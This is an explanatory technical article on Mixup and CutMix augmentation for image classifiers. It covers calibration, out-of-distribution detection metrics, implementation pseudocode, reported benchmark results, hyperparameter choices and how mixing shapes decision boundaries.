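# Mixup and CutMix: training on mixed examples and making synthetic out-of-distribution data

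## Background: classifiers, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

Mixup and CutMix are forms of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered versions of its own examples. Both build each new example from two existing ones. Mixup takes a weighted average of two inputs, such as a photograph of a dog and one of a cat, and averages their labels with the same weights. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one image with the same region of another and weights the two labels by the area each image occupies. Mixup dates from 2017 and CutMix from 2019, and both reduced error rates on ordinary test images with almost no extra computation. But training on mixed examples also changes how confident a classifier is in its answers, and engineers often rely on that confidence to detect mistakes and inputs unlike anything in the training set.

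### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Softmax also divides all of the probability among the listed classes, so a classifier with the classes "cat" and "dog" cannot output "neither".

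Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy between the label $y$ and the prediction $p$:

$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_{k} y_k \log p_k$$

An ordinary label assigns probability 1 to a single class, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model predicts for that class. A correct prediction at 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, at 0.99 a loss of 0.010, and at 0.999 a loss of 0.001. No finite set of logits brings the loss to zero, so raising the correct logit further above the rest always reduces it.

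*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) attributes overconfidence partly to training that continues after a network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. The network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, and a bigger network has more capacity to do this. When a 110-layer network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its predicted probabilities for test images got worse late in training, as measured by cross-entropy, while its test error fell from 29% to 27%.

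Cross-entropy is minimised in expectation by the true class probabilities, so the problem lies in the labels, which don't contain those probabilities. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Mixup Training* that one-class labels leave no room for uncertainty, so a network is in some sense "trained to become overconfident". Mixup and CutMix both produce soft labels, which spread their weight over several classes. If the label is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, the loss is lowest (0.61) when the prediction is also 0.7 and 0.3, which takes a gap of only 0.85 between the two logits. Raising the prediction for dog to 0.99 would more than double the loss, to 1.39.

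### Training on a neighbourhood

Plain training means lowering the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's prediction for input $x_i$. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. It constrains the network at $n$ points and nowhere else, and a network with about as many parameters as there are examples can meet the constraint by memorising them.

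Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, took this weakness as their starting point, together with a remedy that Chapelle and colleagues had described in 2000, vicinal risk minimisation. The remedy swaps each training point for a small cloud of probability around it, its vicinity. Training then lowers the average loss over $m$ "virtual" examples $(x'_j, y'_j)$ from those clouds:

$$R_{\text{vicinal}}(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x'_1), y'_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x'_m), y'_m)}{m}$$

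With a Gaussian cloud, this amounts to adding random noise to each input and keeping its label. The usual augmentations for photographs work the same way, with an image's vicinity made up of its mirror images, slight rotations and mild rescalings. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues objected that these methods require knowing which changes are harmless for a given dataset. They also objected that every neighbour keeps the original's class, so the methods don't describe the space between examples of different classes, such as a dog and a cat.

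Mixup trains a classifier on points along the straight line between any two training images, such as a dog and a cat, and the label changes along the line in proportion to the input. A parameter α controls how far along the line the mixtures tend to fall, and as α approaches 0 the method becomes ordinary training. Mixing across classes appears to matter, because Zhang, Cisse and colleagues did not get the same gains when they mixed only images with the same label. When they mixed images regardless of label, a standard 18-layer network's test error fell from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10.

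An earlier method, Cutout, blanks out a region of each training image so that the network cannot rely on one telling detail, such as a dog's head. To avoid wasting those pixels, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, filled the region with a patch from a second image. They also found mixup's transparent overlays locally ambiguous and unnatural. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a 50-layer network had an error of 23.68% with plain training, 22.58% with mixup and 21.40% with CutMix.

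CutMix is also a vicinal method, in that it trains on virtual examples around the real ones, but it fits that description only loosely. An image that is half one animal and half another may be far from both source images and from anything a camera would produce.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

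$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this directly, because confidence is a continuous quantity and hardly any two predictions share a value. The common workaround, which Guo and colleagues adopted as their main measure, sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions:

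$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

For example, 1,000 predictions might fall into two bins. The first has 600 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 90% are right. The second has 400 with confidence 0.70, of which 80% are right. The first bin is overconfident by 0.05 and contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to the expected calibration error (ECE). The second is underconfident by 0.10 and contributes 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The ECE is therefore 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07.

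ECE uses absolute values so that overconfidence and underconfidence do not cancel out. Over all 1,000 predictions, the average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.86, so comparing only these averages would make this classifier look almost perfectly calibrated. ECE includes both errors but does not show their direction, and a training method that lowers confidence can correct overconfidence and then make the classifier underconfident. A low ECE also does not imply high accuracy. On ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every image has an ECE of zero but is right one time in ten.

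Engineers can also adjust calibration after training. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this leaves accuracy unchanged. Such methods assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If a cat-dog classifier receives a photograph of a bird, both possible answers are wrong, and its confidence no longer indicates how likely it is to be right, even if it was well calibrated on cats and dogs.

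### Two problems that share the name OOD

"Out of distribution" (OOD) covers two problems, which Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) list as separate sources of error in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*. The first is a change in the world. For example, the same plants look very different after rain than after a drought. The second is input that does not belong to the task at all, such as the bird mentioned earlier.

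*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images that leaves the relation between image and label the same, and semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were not in the training set. A classifier should still give the right label under covariate shift. This ability is called OOD robustness or OOD generalisation, and accuracy measures it. If an image belongs to a new class, the classifier has no right label to give, so the system should reject the input, which is called OOD detection.

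Detecting new classes and recognizing familiar classes in a new visual style are separate goals, and a gain on one can be a loss on the other. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested leading detectors and found that they relied heavily on covariate shift, such as a change in visual style, although they were meant to find new classes. Such a detector does well when new classes also come in a new style, but it readily rejects familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. A claim that a training method "improves OOD performance" therefore means little unless the reader knows which goal was measured.

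The mainstream convention, which *COOkeD* (2025) restates, is that shifted images of known classes count as known. But *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) allows that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, people may want to reject anything that departs from the training data, including shifted images of known classes.

Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by how close they are to the known data. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near OOD data differ from the known data only in their classes, while far OOD data also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, whose classes include aeroplanes, birds and trucks, CIFAR-100 is near OOD. Its classes are new, but its images are also small photographs of objects, taken from the same source. Handwritten digits and surface textures are far OOD.

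The line between near and far OOD data is harder to draw for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any object resembles one of them. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the successor benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) put the datasets that were hardest for detectors in the near group. Near OOD data are therefore harder than far OOD data on ImageNet partly because the groups were chosen by difficulty.

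### Scoring a detector

A detector computes a score for each input and accepts the input as known if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence,

$$s(x) = \max_k\, p_k(x),$$

the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it in the paper that, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), coined the term "out-of-distribution detection".

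Confidence can help detect OOD inputs even when a classifier is highly confident on them, because a detector only needs known inputs to score higher. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, but real digits usually got higher confidence still. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank known inputs above OOD ones. The curve plots the share of known inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts by mistake, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the probability that a random known input outscores a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For digits against noise, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.90.

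For example, suppose four known inputs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four outliers score 0.85, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The known inputs at 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than all four outliers, and those at 0.80 and 0.60 score higher than all but the outlier at 0.85. So 14 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.875. Halving all eight scores would ruin any calibration they had but leave the AUROC unchanged, so good calibration and good detection need not go together.

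AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. TNR95, the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs a detector rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. With four known inputs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.60. Three of the four outliers score below it, so TNR95 is 75%. Many papers give the complement, FPR95, which is 25% here. If the remaining outlier scored 0.61 instead of 0.85, AUROC would rise to 0.94, but TNR95 would stay at 75%.

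These definitions treat known inputs as the positive class, as Yang and colleagues do, whereas Zhang, Yang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Switching the positive class doesn't change AUROC, provided the signs of the scores are also reversed, but it does change what FPR95 measures. FPR95 becomes the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the example, that share is 50%, because catching the outlier at 0.85 also means flagging the known inputs at 0.80 and 0.60. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers should first check which class each paper treats as positive.

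The maximum softmax probability detects OOD inputs fairly well on real data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.88 on near and 0.91 on far OOD data for CIFAR-10, and 0.76 and 0.85 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC was higher on near data (0.80) than on far data (0.78), which shows that far OOD data is not always easier to detect.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, doubt that better confidence scores can ever reliably separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence measures how clearly one known label beats the others, not whether the input belongs to any known class. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will give an aeroplane high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate the two animals. It will give an ambiguous photograph of a cat low confidence, so a detector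 that relies on confidence will wrongly reject the photograph.

Measuring distance in the network's internal features has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a detector based on feature distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The overlap also affects softmax confidence, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

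Li and colleagues argue that there is a limit to how well the maximum softmax probability can perform, but they grant that it remains among the best performers on current benchmarks, so their argument is no reason to discard it. They make the same objection to outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give near-uniform predictions on a collection of real outliers, because this method still works by making the classifier unsure which known label to assign.

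## How to build a mixup or CutMix example

Mixup and CutMix change the training examples one batch at a time. Each adds a few lines to an ordinary training loop, between loading a batch of images and computing the loss. At test time the network receives unmixed images.

### Mixup

Take two training examples, $(x_a, y_a)$ and $(x_b, y_b)$, where each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. Mixup combines them with a mixing ratio λ between 0 and 1:

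$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)\, x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)\, y_b$$

The code draws the mixing ratio from Beta(α, α), a distribution symmetric around 0.5. It shuffles a copy of the batch and pairs each image with the one in the same position in the copy. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tried loading a second batch for the partners, but shuffling a single batch worked equally well and meant reading less data.

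```
lam   = beta(alpha, alpha)       # one draw for the whole batch
perm  = random_permutation(n)    # n = batch size
x_mix = lam * x + (1 - lam) * x[perm]
y_mix = lam * y + (1 - lam) * y[perm]
loss  = cross_entropy(net(x_mix), y_mix)
```

Randomly shuffling a batch to choose partners pairs, on average, one image with itself, and that image stays unmixed. The shuffle also pairs some images with others of the same class, so their labels still contain only one class.

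Suppose three pixels of a dog photograph have brightness 200, 120 and 40, the same pixels of a cat photograph have 100, 20 and 240, and λ is 0.8. The first mixed pixel is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180, and the other two are 100 and 80. With the classes dog, cat and bird, the label is (0.8, 0.2, 0). If the network predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the loss is

$$-0.8 \ln 0.6 - 0.2 \ln 0.3 = 0.409 + 0.241 = 0.65.$$

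The two terms are the ordinary losses for "dog" and for "cat", weighted by 0.8 and 0.2. Software that accepts only class numbers as labels can therefore compute the loss once for each original label and take the weighted average.

Because the label is soft, the loss cannot fall below 0.50 here. With α = 1, the lowest possible loss also averages 0.50 over pairs from different classes. A higher training loss than in plain training therefore doesn't indicate a problem, and mixed and plain training should be compared on unmixed validation images.

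### CutMix

CutMix uses the same shuffled pairs and the same kind of draw for λ, but each pixel comes from only one of the two images. A mask $M$ contains 0 inside a rectangle and 1 outside it:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_a + (1 - M) \odot x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)\, y_b$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The rectangle should cover a share 1 − λ of the image and have the image's own proportions. If its sides are $cW$ and $cH$, for an image of width $W$ and height $H$, its area is $c^2WH$. Setting this equal to $(1-\lambda)WH$ gives $c = \sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so the sides are

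$$W\sqrt{1-\lambda} \quad \text{and} \quad H\sqrt{1-\lambda}.$$

The centre of the rectangle can fall anywhere in the image, so part of the rectangle often lies outside. The code clips the rectangle at the image's edge, which makes the pasted area smaller than 1 − λ of the image, so λ needs correcting before the labels are mixed.

Take a 32×32 image with λ = 0.75. The sides are 32 × √0.25 = 16 pixels. If the centre is at (4, 4), the box runs from −4 to 12 in both directions, and clipping leaves 0 to 12. The pasted patch has 12 × 12 = 144 of the 1,024 pixels, so

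$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{144}{1024} = 0.859.$$

Without the correction, the label would give the second image a weight of 0.25 for 14% of the pixels.

```
lam    = beta(alpha, alpha)
perm   = random_permutation(n)
cx, cy = uniform(0, W), uniform(0, H)
bw, bh = W * sqrt(1 - lam), H * sqrt(1 - lam)
left   = round(max(cx - bw/2, 0))
right  = round(min(cx + bw/2, W))
top    = round(max(cy - bh/2, 0))
bottom = round(min(cy + bh/2, H))
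x_mix  = copy(x)
x_mix[:, :, top:bottom, left:right] = x[perm][:, :, top:bottom, left:right]
lam    = 1 - (right - left) * (bottom - top) / (W * H)
y_mix  = lam * y + (1 - lam) * y[perm]
loss   = cross_entropy(net(x_mix), y_mix)
```

The algorithm in the appendix of Yun and colleagues' paper includes the same correction, with a comment that it adjusts λ to the exact area ratio. But it computes the box sides as √(1−λ), without the factors $W$ and $H$ that appear in the main text. Code that copies these lines literally would produce boxes at most one pixel wide. The corrected λ would then stay close to 1, so the mistake would be easy to miss because training would run normally, with almost no mixing.

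Clipping is common. At λ = 0.75, a box with a random centre crosses an edge three-quarters of the time, and the average patch covers about 19% of the image instead of 25%. Averaged over all λ with α = 1, the patch covers about 32% of the image, compared with 50% without clipping. The image that receives the patch therefore contributes more on average than the image that supplies it, even though the Beta distribution is symmetric.

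Area is also an imperfect measure of content. A patch that covers 30% of the picture may contain a cat's whole face or only carpet, and the label is 0.3 cat in both cases. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* that CutMix keeps objects sharp but may leave out their most informative parts. Later methods choose the patch by saliency, an estimate of which pixels matter most for the class. This takes more computation than choosing a random box, which takes almost none.

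### What the methods did for accuracy

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues trained several networks on ImageNet with plain training and with mixup, both with the usual random crops and flips. Yun and colleagues later compared plain training, mixup and CutMix over a longer run. Shen and colleagues list a third set of results, taken from earlier work. All three sets include ResNet-50, the 50-layer network from the background section, and give the percentage of 50,000 validation images that it misclassified. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

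| Source | Epochs | Plain training | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 90 | 23.5 | 23.3 | – |
| Shen and colleagues | 100 | 24.03 | 22.97 | 22.92 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 23.6 | 22.1 | – |
| Yun and colleagues | 300 | 23.68 | 22.58 | 21.40 |

The gain at 90 epochs is 100 images out of 50,000, and a different random seed might erase it. At 200 epochs the gain is 1.5 points, because the extra epochs lowered the error with mixup by 1.2 points but did not help plain training. A short run that shows no benefit is therefore not an adequate test of mixup. Larger networks gained more at 90 epochs. Mixup lowered the error of a 101-layer ResNet by 0.6 points at 90 epochs and by 1.2 at 200.

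CutMix may depend on training length even more. It beat mixup by 1.18 points at 300 epochs but by only 0.05 at 100. The two comparisons also differ in other ways, such as the 100-epoch runs changing the image size partway through, so the shorter schedule may not fully explain the smaller gap. Yun and colleagues found that both methods need more epochs to converge, so they trained every network for 300. They also reported each network's best epoch instead of its last, which makes all their error rates somewhat too low.

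On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues averaged three runs of a large network called PyramidNet-200. The error was 16.45% with plain training, 15.63% with mixup and 14.47% with CutMix. They then changed one part of CutMix at a time:

| Version of CutMix | Error on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 14.47 |
| Probability of using CutMix rises from 0 to 1 during training | 14.72 |
| Box always 16×16 | 14.97 |
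| Label always half and half | 15.17 |
| Label of the larger part only | 15.89 |
| Box centres concentrated near the middle of the image | 15.95 |
| No CutMix | 16.45 |

Labeling an image with only the class of its larger part loses more than two thirds of the gain. Labeling it as half of each class keeps about two thirds of the gain, even though those shares are wrong for nearly every image. Including both classes therefore seems to matter more than getting their shares exactly right.

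The placement of the box matters just as much. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so a central box often covers the object in one image with the object from the other. The label still gives weight to the covered object, even though it may be almost entirely hidden. This is a plausible reason for the poor result, though Yun and colleagues did not test it.

### Why CutMix can help a network locate objects

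Yun and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained only on class labels could locate objects. They computed a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that contribute to the score for a class, and drew a box around its largest hot region. A prediction counted as correct if the class was right and the predicted and true boxes overlapped by more than half of the area they covered together.

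| ResNet-50 trained with | ImageNet (% located) | Bird species (% located) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 46.30 | 49.41 |
| Mixup | 45.84 | 49.30 |
| Cutout | 46.69 | 52.78 |
| CutMix | 47.25 | 54.81 |

A classifier can often recognize a dog from its head alone, and its heat map then covers only the head. CutMix frequently pastes a patch from another image over the head while the label keeps a share of "dog", so the network has to learn from legs, fur and tail as well. Cutout has a similar effect. With mixup the head is always visible, if only faintly, and the network can keep relying on it. Yun and colleagues suggest that the blurred overlays may push the network towards the most distinctive details, since these are the easiest to pick out.

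The bird results fit this explanation well, but the ImageNet results are weaker evidence because better classification could account for CutMix's whole gain there. A prediction counted only if its class was right, and CutMix also improved classification. Dividing each ImageNet localisation score by the accuracy of the corresponding classifier suggests that plain training located about 61% of the objects it recognized, CutMix 60% and mixup 59%. These estimates are rough because the localisation networks had a modified final block and further training.

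Mixup sometimes beats plain training. With VGG, an older network, it raised the score on birds from 37.12% to 41.73%, though CutMix reached 52.53%. In the ImageNet test by Shen and colleagues, which required an overlap of only a quarter, mixup scored 55.07%, CutMix 54.91% and plain training 54.36%.

CutMix's advantage was clearer when Yun and colleagues used the trained networks as the starting point for an object detector, Faster R-CNN. On a standard detection benchmark, the detector's mean average precision was 75.6 with the plain network, 73.9 with the mixup network and 76.7 with the CutMix network. There is therefore more reason to choose CutMix when the classifier will be the basis for a detector than when only class labels are needed.

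### Choosing α

The parameter α sets how strongly the two images mix. At α = 1 every λ is equally likely. Below 1 most draws fall near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, and above 1 they gather around 0.5. The average share of the weaker image makes the values easier to compare:

| α | Average share of the weaker image | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | Mixup with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 2017 |
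| 0.4 | 16% | Mixup with larger networks on ImageNet, 2017 |
| 0.8 | 23% | Mixup in ImageNet recipes of 2026 |
| 1 | 25% | Mixup on CIFAR; CutMix (before clipping) |
| 32 | 45% | Mixup on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomised |

Zhang and colleagues found that mixup improved on plain training on ImageNet when α was between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values led to underfitting, meaning the network no longer fit even its training data well. They used α = 1 in their main CIFAR experiments. As a partial explanation, they reported that a network trained only on half-and-half averages, the limit of a very large α, still fit the real CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, but that its training error rose significantly on ImageNet. They conjectured that a network with more capacity would tolerate a larger α, but had no good theory of which value is best.

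Their experiment with spoken commands supports the conjecture. The test error of LeNet, a small network, rose from 10.3% with plain training to 10.8% at α = 0.1 and 11.3% at α = 0.2, while the error of the larger VGG-11 fell from 4.6% to 3.8% and then 3.4% at the same settings. Training length probably matters too, because Yun and colleagues trained with mixup on ImageNet for 300 epochs and got better results with α = 1.0, far outside the original range, than with 0.5. A reasonable starting value is about 0.2 for a small network or a short schedule, while 0.8 or 1 can work for a large network with a long schedule. Choosing α is easier for CutMix, because every value that Yun and colleagues tried between 0.1 and 4 beat plain training on CIFAR-100, and α = 1 was best.

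Data with wrong labels needs much stronger mixing. When Zhang and colleagues randomised half of the labels in CIFAR-10, the test error at the end of training was 44.6% without mixup, because the network had memorised the false labels, and 12.7% with mixup at α = 32.

Other settings may need to change along with α. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also reduces overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues found that mixup worked better with a weaker penalty than the one that suited plain training. Testing mixup with settings tuned for plain training can therefore understate its benefit. α also affects the network's confidence, so the best value for accuracy may not be the best for calibration.

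### Choosing partners

Random partners from all classes worked best. Zhang and colleagues compared several rules for CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network:

| Partner | Label | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | One class | 5.53 |
| Near neighbour, same class | One class | 5.45 |
| Random, same class | One class | 5.23 |
| Random, any class | Class of the larger share | 5.17 |
| Near neighbour, any class | Mixed | 4.98 |
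| Random, any class | Mixed | 4.24 |

All of these figures use the weaker penalty, which suits mixup. Plain training does better with the stronger penalty, at 5.18%, so mixing within a class doesn't improve on well-tuned plain training. Mixing across classes without mixing the labels doesn't either. The benefit appears only when the code mixes examples across classes and also mixes their labels.

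The near-neighbour rule within a class resembles SMOTE, a 2002 method for datasets in which some classes are rare. In *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attribute the difference between SMOTE and mixup to their purposes. SMOTE interpolates between neighbours in a rare class to produce more examples of it, while mixup is a general method and picks its pairs at random. Mixing random pairs from different classes risks manifold intrusion, in which a mixture resembles a third class that is not included in its label.

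Mixup can also combine more than two images, drawing their shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to any number of parts. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing three or more images added computation but brought no further gain. Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, did get a gain by mixing embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before its final classifying layer. Their method, MultiMix, blends all 128 embeddings in a batch 1,000 times, with different shares each time. This takes little computation because only the last layer has to process the results. MultiMix raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 76.69% with plain training to 81.82%. Going from pairs to the whole batch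 contributed 1 to 1.8 points of that gain.

Shen and colleagues mixed only two images at a time but drew several values of λ for each pair. Their method has almost the same name, multi-mix. For each pair, it produces $K$ mixtures at different points along the line between the two images and averages their losses. In the CutMix version, the $K$ boxes are nested and share a centre. Shen and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient, the random noise in each training step, falls as $K$ grows.

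Shen and colleagues set $K$ to 5 and applied the method to puzzle-mix, which selects image regions by saliency. On CIFAR-100 the error fell from 19.74% to 18.23%. Some of this improvement comes from showing the network five times as many examples per step. Batch augmentation with mixup reached 19.41% with an equally large batch, so using several points on the same line accounts for about 1.2 percentage points. On ImageNet the improvement over puzzle-mix was only 0.25 percentage points, and ordinary mixup and CutMix gained relatively little from extra values of λ. For these basic methods, the added training time is hard to justify.

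### Mixing inside the network

Manifold mixup applies the same averaging to a hidden layer, where the numbers represent features of the image instead of pixels. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) describes five steps:

1. Pick a random layer $k$ from a list of permitted layers, which may include the input.
2. Run two batches through the network up to layer $k$, giving $g_k(x)$ and $g_k(x')$. In practice the second batch is a shuffled copy of the first.
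3. Draw λ from Beta(α, α) and mix both the hidden values and the labels: $\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x')$ and $\lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'$.
4. Run the mixture through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss and update all layers, including those before layer $k$.

If the list contains only the input, this is ordinary mixup. The conference version, *Manifold Mixup* (2019), aims to make predictions less confident between hidden representations and decision boundaries smoother at several levels of the network.

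Results differ on whether manifold mixup or mixup is more accurate. Shen and colleagues list an error of 21.62% for manifold mixup and 22.49% for mixup on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer network, but 23.30% and 22.97%, respectively, on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues found the two nearly equal on ImageNet (22.50% and 22.58%) and mixup more accurate on CIFAR-100.

The choice of layer seems to explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues had tried mixing at one fixed layer on CIFAR-10. The error was 4.24% at the input, 4.44% before the first block of layers and 5.95%, worse than plain training, before the fourth. CutMix also worked best on the image itself. But Venkataramanan and colleagues got the best accuracy from MultiMix when they mixed at the deepest layer. MultiMix creates far more mixtures, though, and their training used ordinary input mixup on about half of the batches. With simple pairs, the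 input is the safer default for images.

### Mixing text

Inputs can be averaged only if they are the same size and made of continuous numbers. Images meet this condition, and so does sound once it is converted into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. Sentences do not, because they differ in length and no word is 70% of the way from "dog" to "cat".

Kim, Jeong and Cho (2021), in *LINDA*, review three ways around the problem and find fault with each:

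- Pad the shorter sentence with blank tokens until the lengths match, then mix. It is unclear what a blank token means, so it is also unclear what a mixture of a word and a blank means.
- Mix the embeddings of individual words, which are lists of numbers and can be averaged. Mixing word by word may not produce anything like a mixture of the two sentences.
- Mix one embedding per sentence, inside the classifier. This suits classification, but the embeddings keep changing as the classifier trains, so the same mixture means something different later on.

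The third option is close to manifold mixup and is the simplest to add to an existing text classifier, because each sentence is already a fixed-length list of numbers.

LINDA instead trains a separate network to generate a new sentence between two given ones. It encodes both, stretches or shrinks the encodings to an intermediate length, averages them and decodes the result into words. For sentences of 8 and 12 tokens with a share of 0.25 for the first, the intermediate length is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 12 = 11. Kim and colleagues trained it on a million sentence pairs from Wikipedia. They report that it improves text classification more than earlier augmentation methods on data like the training set, and gives competitive results on data from elsewhere. The paper's label formula swaps the two shares relative to its training loss, so a reimplementation should give the larger label weight to the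 sentence with the larger share.

### What recipes use in 2026

Recipes for training image models still include both methods and usually alternate between them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) lists eight recipes used to train models in timm, a widely used library of image classifiers. All eight use mixup, and seven also use CutMix. The recipes train for 100 to 800 epochs.

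The conventional settings are α = 0.8 for mixup and α = 1 for CutMix, with one of the two chosen at random with equal probability. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) applies this to every batch when training on ImageNet from scratch, and describes it as established practice. *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses the same values to fine-tune a vision transformer for 100 epochs. There is a reasonable case for alternating, since mixup blends whole images and CutMix forces the network to work with parts, but the convention alone isn't evidence that alternating works better than CutMix by itself.

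Both recipes also add label smoothing of 0.1, which takes a tenth of each label and spreads it evenly over all classes. A mixed label of 0.8 and 0.2 becomes about 0.72 and 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 shared among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This makes the targets softer than mixing alone would, so a model's low confidence may not come from mixing alone.

Two details of *TreemapMix* (2026), which proposes a method for mixing several images, affect how to read its comparisons. The paper cuts the reference schedules from 450 or 600 epochs to 110 to save computation, while *OA-CutMix* (2026), a proposed correction to the label bias of CutMix, trains for 400 epochs on CIFAR-100. Mixup gained most from long training in the original experiments, so results from short runs may not carry over to full ones. *TreemapMix* also has a setting labelled "No Aug" that turns off crops, flips and other changes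 to single images but keeps mixup and CutMix on.

Some recipes leave mixing out. In the main experiments of *The Shape of Events* (2026), one teacher and its student use mixup and CutMix, while the other teachers, including ResNet-50, use neither. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model Is Available?* (2026) trains X-ray classifiers under two recipes, one with mixup at α = 0.4 and one without mixup. The recipes also differ in loss function, batch size and learning rate, so comparing their results would not isolate the effect of mixup.

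## What mixing does to the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its two most likely classes tie. Plain training controls predictions only at the training examples, so the boundary can run almost anywhere in the gaps between them. Mixup and CutMix add training examples in those gaps.

### The straight line between two examples

Suppose each input is a single number, with one training example of class 0 at −1 and one of class 1 at +1. Plain training requires the predicted probability of class 1 to be low at −1 and high at +1. A prediction that jumps from near 0 to near 1 meets these requirements equally well whether it jumps at x = −0.8 or x = 0.8.

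With mixup, a mixture that contains a share $s$ of the example at +1 lands at

$$x = s \cdot 1 + (1-s)\cdot(-1) = 2s - 1,$$

and its label gives class 1 a probability of $s$. Solving for $s$ gives $s = (1+x)/2$. All mixtures at the same $x$ therefore have the same label. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the label, so the best prediction between the two examples is a straight line:

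$$p(\text{class 1} \mid x) = \frac{1+x}{2}$$

The boundary is at 0, halfway between the examples, and the probability of class 1 at $x = 0.5$ is 0.75. Changing α changes how often mixtures land at each $x$ but not the probability of class 1 there, so the boundary stays at 0.

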